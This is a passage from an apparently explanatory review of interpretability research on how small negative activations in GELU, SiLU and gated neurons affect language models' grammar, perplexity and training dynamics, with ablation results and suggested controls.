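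Kong and colleagues argue that researchers kept this habit after models stopped using ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, for example, described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". Developers adopted GELU and SiLU mainly because they make training easier, but both functions can also output small negative values.

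| Pre-activation | After ReLU | After GELU | After SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000 | −0.033 |

As the pre-activation falls, the output first drops to a minimum and then rises back towards zero, so a moderately negative pre-activation has a larger effect than a very negative one. In a gated block, the output is also multiplied by the "up" value, which can make it larger in magnitude. For example, a gate value of −0.25 and an "up" value of 8 give an activation of −2.

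### Removing only the negative values

To test whether models use this range, Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each layer. They replaced each neuron's pre-activation $a$ with $\max(a,0)$, which sets negative values to zero, as ReLU would. Perplexity doubled in Llama and Mistral 7B when they did this to 2% of neurons, and in Qwen3 8B when they did it to 5%.

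Higher perplexity doesn't by itself show that grammar has suffered, so Kong and colleagues used two controls. The first applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons. The second applied it to the most Gaussian neurons in each layer, changing enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the main experiment did. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

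They tested the model's grammar on two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE) has about 350,000 pairs covering subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words like "ever" that need a negative context. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs in 13 broader categories. The table shows percent accuracy.

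| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSE, unmodified | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| TSE, top 1% of Wasserstein neurons | 55.2 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| TSE, matched control | 85.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| BLiMP, unmodified | 81.2 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| BLiMP, top 1% of Wasserstein neurons | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.6 |
| BLiMP, matched control | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while the matched control did no harm. Changing 1% of neurons at random moved every score by at most 0.3 points.

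Llama and Mistral showed the opposite pattern on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Llama's average score fell by 3.9 points with the Wasserstein neurons and by 10.6 with the matched control, while Mistral's fell by 1.0 and 8.1 points. This is good evidence that the Wasserstein neurons' negative values matter more for some abilities than for others, since a broken model would do badly on everything.

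The result in Qwen is weaker. Changing the Wasserstein neurons lowered its TSE score by 6.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the control, and its BLiMP score by 1.9 points, compared with 1.2. The average drops on the general tests were similar, at 2.0 and 1.7 points. Changing the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than the control on four of those tests and less on the other four. Part of the reason may be that changing 1% of neurons is a milder intervention in Qwen, where it takes 5% to double perplexity. Repeating the grammar tests in Qwen with 5% of neurons would show whether the effect is smaller or just needs more neurons.

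### Why the two grammar tests disagree

Llama originally beat guessing by 34 points on TSE and 31 on BLiMP. It lost 29 of those points on TSE but only 4 on BLiMP. If these neurons were essential to grammar in general, the BLiMP score should have fallen much further.

BLiMP covers more phenomena, so a large effect on a few of them would look smaller in the average. Kong and colleagues did find uneven effects when they divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups and changed one group at a time. On BLiMP, errors rose most for ellipsis (sentences that leave out repeated words) and subject–verb agreement. The first few layers mattered most on both tests. Changing only the first four increased TSE errors on words like "ever" by 20%, and errors kept growing as they changed more groups.

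The TSE scores may also reflect something other than grammar. For example, a pair might contrast "No farmers have ever smiled" with "Most farmers have ever smiled". Because the test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, the result depends partly on the probabilities the model assigns to "No" and "Most" at the start of a sentence. If the intervention made "Most" more likely everywhere, the model would fail many such pairs without losing any knowledge about "ever".

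Two results make this a serious possibility. The matched control raised TSE accuracy above that of the unmodified model in both Llama and Mistral, even though it damaged both models in other ways. In Llama, the Wasserstein intervention also made determiners (words such as "the" and "most") harder to predict than the control did. The same was true of punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not of nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Comparing only the probability of "ever" after each opening could separate the two explanations.

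The token results are useful evidence because they come from ordinary Wikipedia text rather than artificial sentence pairs. They suggest that the intervention particularly affects function words and punctuation. The BLiMP scores fit this narrower claim better than they fit a loss of grammar.

Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama when they selected neurons by mapping difficulty. This adds little independent support, because the two measures pick mostly the same neurons. In each layer of Llama, the top 1% lists from the two measures share 80% to 91% of their neurons.

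### Neuron 5176

Neuron 5176 in Pythia-1.4B mostly separates function words such as "for" and "the", which suggests a possible role for negative activations. Kong and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and examined the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to the distance between their input vectors.

In eight of the ten pairs, both words had negative values, one much more negative than the other, although one might expect such a neuron to give one word a positive value and the other a negative one.

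Pythia uses GELU, which preserves only part of that difference. If one word has a pre-activation of −0.5 and the other −3, their activations are −0.154 and −0.004, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.15. How much of a gap remains depends on where the two values lie. Pre-activations of −3 and −5 are practically identical after GELU, and so are −0.5 and −1.05, which lie on either side of the function's minimum. The neuron can therefore pass on whether a value is slightly or very negative, but not a fine scale of negative values.

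In the same block, neuron 4093 mostly separates past-tense verbs from other tokens, and neuron 4457 separates prepositions from determiners. Function words are common in any text, so Kong and colleagues compared how often each part of speech appeared in each neuron's 50 most separated pairs with how often it appeared overall. The relevant categories were still heavily over-represented in the pairs.

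They then took the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty and counted how often both values in their most separated pairs were negative. In Pythia-1.4B, both were negative in at least 30% of the pairs in every layer except the first, and the share was highest in the second layer. Pairs with two positive values were rare. In Llama, most pairs had one positive and one negative value, though pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers than in later ones.

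These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of a neuron's pre-activations are negative, 64% of random pairs will have two negative values. Comparing the most separated pairs with random pairs from the same neuron would show whether the neuron is especially likely to separate words below zero.

In Llama, removing negative values harmed grammar most in the layers with more negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive because of a confound. Their intervention turns a pair at −0.5 and −3 into two zeros, which erases the difference, whereas a pair at 1 and −2 becomes 1 and 0 and remains distinct. Layers with many negative pairs would therefore lose more distinctions, whether or not those distinctions had anything special to do with grammar.

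The evidence also doesn't fully connect the mechanism to the main result. The clearest examples of words separated below zero come from Pythia, while the largest drops in grammar scores come from Llama and Mistral. This separation is less common in Llama, whose gated neurons multiply each small negative value by an "up" value that changes from token to token.

### Changing the sign instead of removing the value

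Kong and colleagues also compared four changes to the SiLU function in the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance:

- Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive pre-activations only had very little effect.
- Setting negative values to zero did considerable harm.
- Setting positive values to zero did more, which suggests that the positive side still carries most of the information.
- Reversing the sign of the negative values after SiLU, so that −0.2 became +0.2, did the most harm when they changed 2% of neurons. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

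They conclude that the sign of these small values carries essential information. Reversing the sign keeps each value's size, so the damage is unlikely to come from a change in the overall scale of the activations, which later normalisation steps depend on.

But reversing a value also moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so the squared change in the block's output is four times as large. It also gives later layers wrong information, which, as with resampling, can do more harm than removing information. A useful control would be to triple the negative values, turning −0.2 into −0.6, which is a change of the same size as the reversal but keeps the original sign. If tripling did far less damage than reversal, the sign itself would clearly matter.

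The original experiment set negative values to zero, which removes both the differences between them and their average. If a neuron's gate value is around −0.2 on most tokens, later layers may have adapted to that level. Another control would replace each negative gate value with the neuron's average negative gate value, which keeps the level and removes only the differences. If grammar scores fell just as far, that would be much stronger evidence that models distinguish words by how negative a neuron's gate value is.

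### How these neurons develop in training

Kong and colleagues extended the earlier finding from one layer of Pythia-1.4B across the Pythia models, whose developers released many intermediate versions from training. They took the 1% of neurons in each model's second block with the highest Wasserstein distance at the end of training and traced them back through these versions. In most models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, these neurons became strongly non-Gaussian within 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Their weights changed direction faster than the layer's average during this period and more slowly afterwards.

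Some rise was inevitable because the neurons were chosen for their high final values. The timing is more informative, since the rise could have been gradual over the whole of training. Maximum distances were generally higher in larger models. *Input differentiation via negative computation*, an earlier workshop paper by Kong, Ning and Shavit, also reports that such neurons are more common and learn faster in larger models.

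The neurons' average Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian rose together with TSE accuracy over training. This is weak evidence of a connection, since many things improve early in training. A better test was to remove the negative values of the top 5% of neurons in Pythia-1.4B at each checkpoint. This caused more grammatical errors the further the neurons were from a Gaussian. The random and matched controls showed little or no trend at the same checkpoints, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because early models have learned less grammar.

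The share of separated pairs with two negative values also rose quickly in the second layer. At the start of training, nearly all the most separated pairs had one positive and one negative value, as expected for distributions centred near zero, whose most distant values lie on opposite sides of zero. If training merely shifted these distributions downwards, more pairs would have two negative values even if the neurons still separated the same words.

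These experiments don't show that a model needs negative values to handle grammar. OPT writes grammatical English with ReLU, which outputs no negative values, and Kong and colleagues found no comparable structure among the negative pre-activations of its Wasserstein neurons. During training, a model probably learns to use whatever values its activation function allows, and then depends on them.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports a parallel result for positive values. Small models trained from the start with a limit on large positive gate values performed almost as well as ordinary SwiGLU models. But suppressing those values in models already trained without a limit raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.40 with 9 million parameters and by 0.12 to 0.96 with 30 million, depending on the method. This may also be why GELU and SiLU models are hard to convert to ReLU after training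 without losing performance, a difficulty that Kong and colleagues connect with their own results.

### Signs in gated neurons

Kong and colleagues published their findings at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but no independent team seems to have repeated the grammar experiments. Other work supports the more general point that negative gate values can matter. For example, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found English neurons that methods counting positive values miss.

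Gerstner and Schütze studied a different neuron, number 9634 in the last layer of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B. A gated neuron's gate and "up" values can each be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. For *GLUScope* (2026), they built a tool that shows, for each combination, how often it occurs in 20 million tokens of text and which examples produce the largest activations.

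The neuron's output weights point towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes that word more likely. Both sets of input weights point away from "again". The neuron's largest activations, which reach 3.48 and −5.12, occur when the gate is positive, and most of them have no obvious connection with the word.

When both inputs are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens, the pattern is much clearer. The largest activations in this group often come just before a likely "again", for example on "once" in "once again", and the neuron strengthens the model's existing tendency to predict that word. These activations never exceed 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would not include them. They are still not negligible, because SiLU never goes below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate requires an "up" value of −5.7 or lower.

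This is a single neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they chose their examples from the last layers because they expected to be able to interpret them. They inferred the neuron's effect on "again" from its weights and activations but didn't ablate it, so they haven't measured how much the model relies on it. The case does show that the same neuron can do different things depending on the signs of its inputs, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the final activation.

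Other evidence suggests that small activations of this kind matter little for most predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as two separate features. For each token, they kept only the largest activations in each layer (about 50 worked well) and set the rest to zero. Activations that large almost always have a positive gate value, because negative gate values have a floor that keeps the resulting activations small.

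In Gemma 3 4B, this gave poor predictions at first. Training a linear map to correct each block's output brought the predictions closer to the original model's than those obtained with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block with a small number of active features. The large activations therefore seem to contain most of what the model needs for typical text. But the linear map may have made up for some of what the small activations contribute, and an average over ordinary predictions could hide losses on particular constructions. Running TSE and BLiMP on the corrected model would show whether it can handle grammar without the small negative values.
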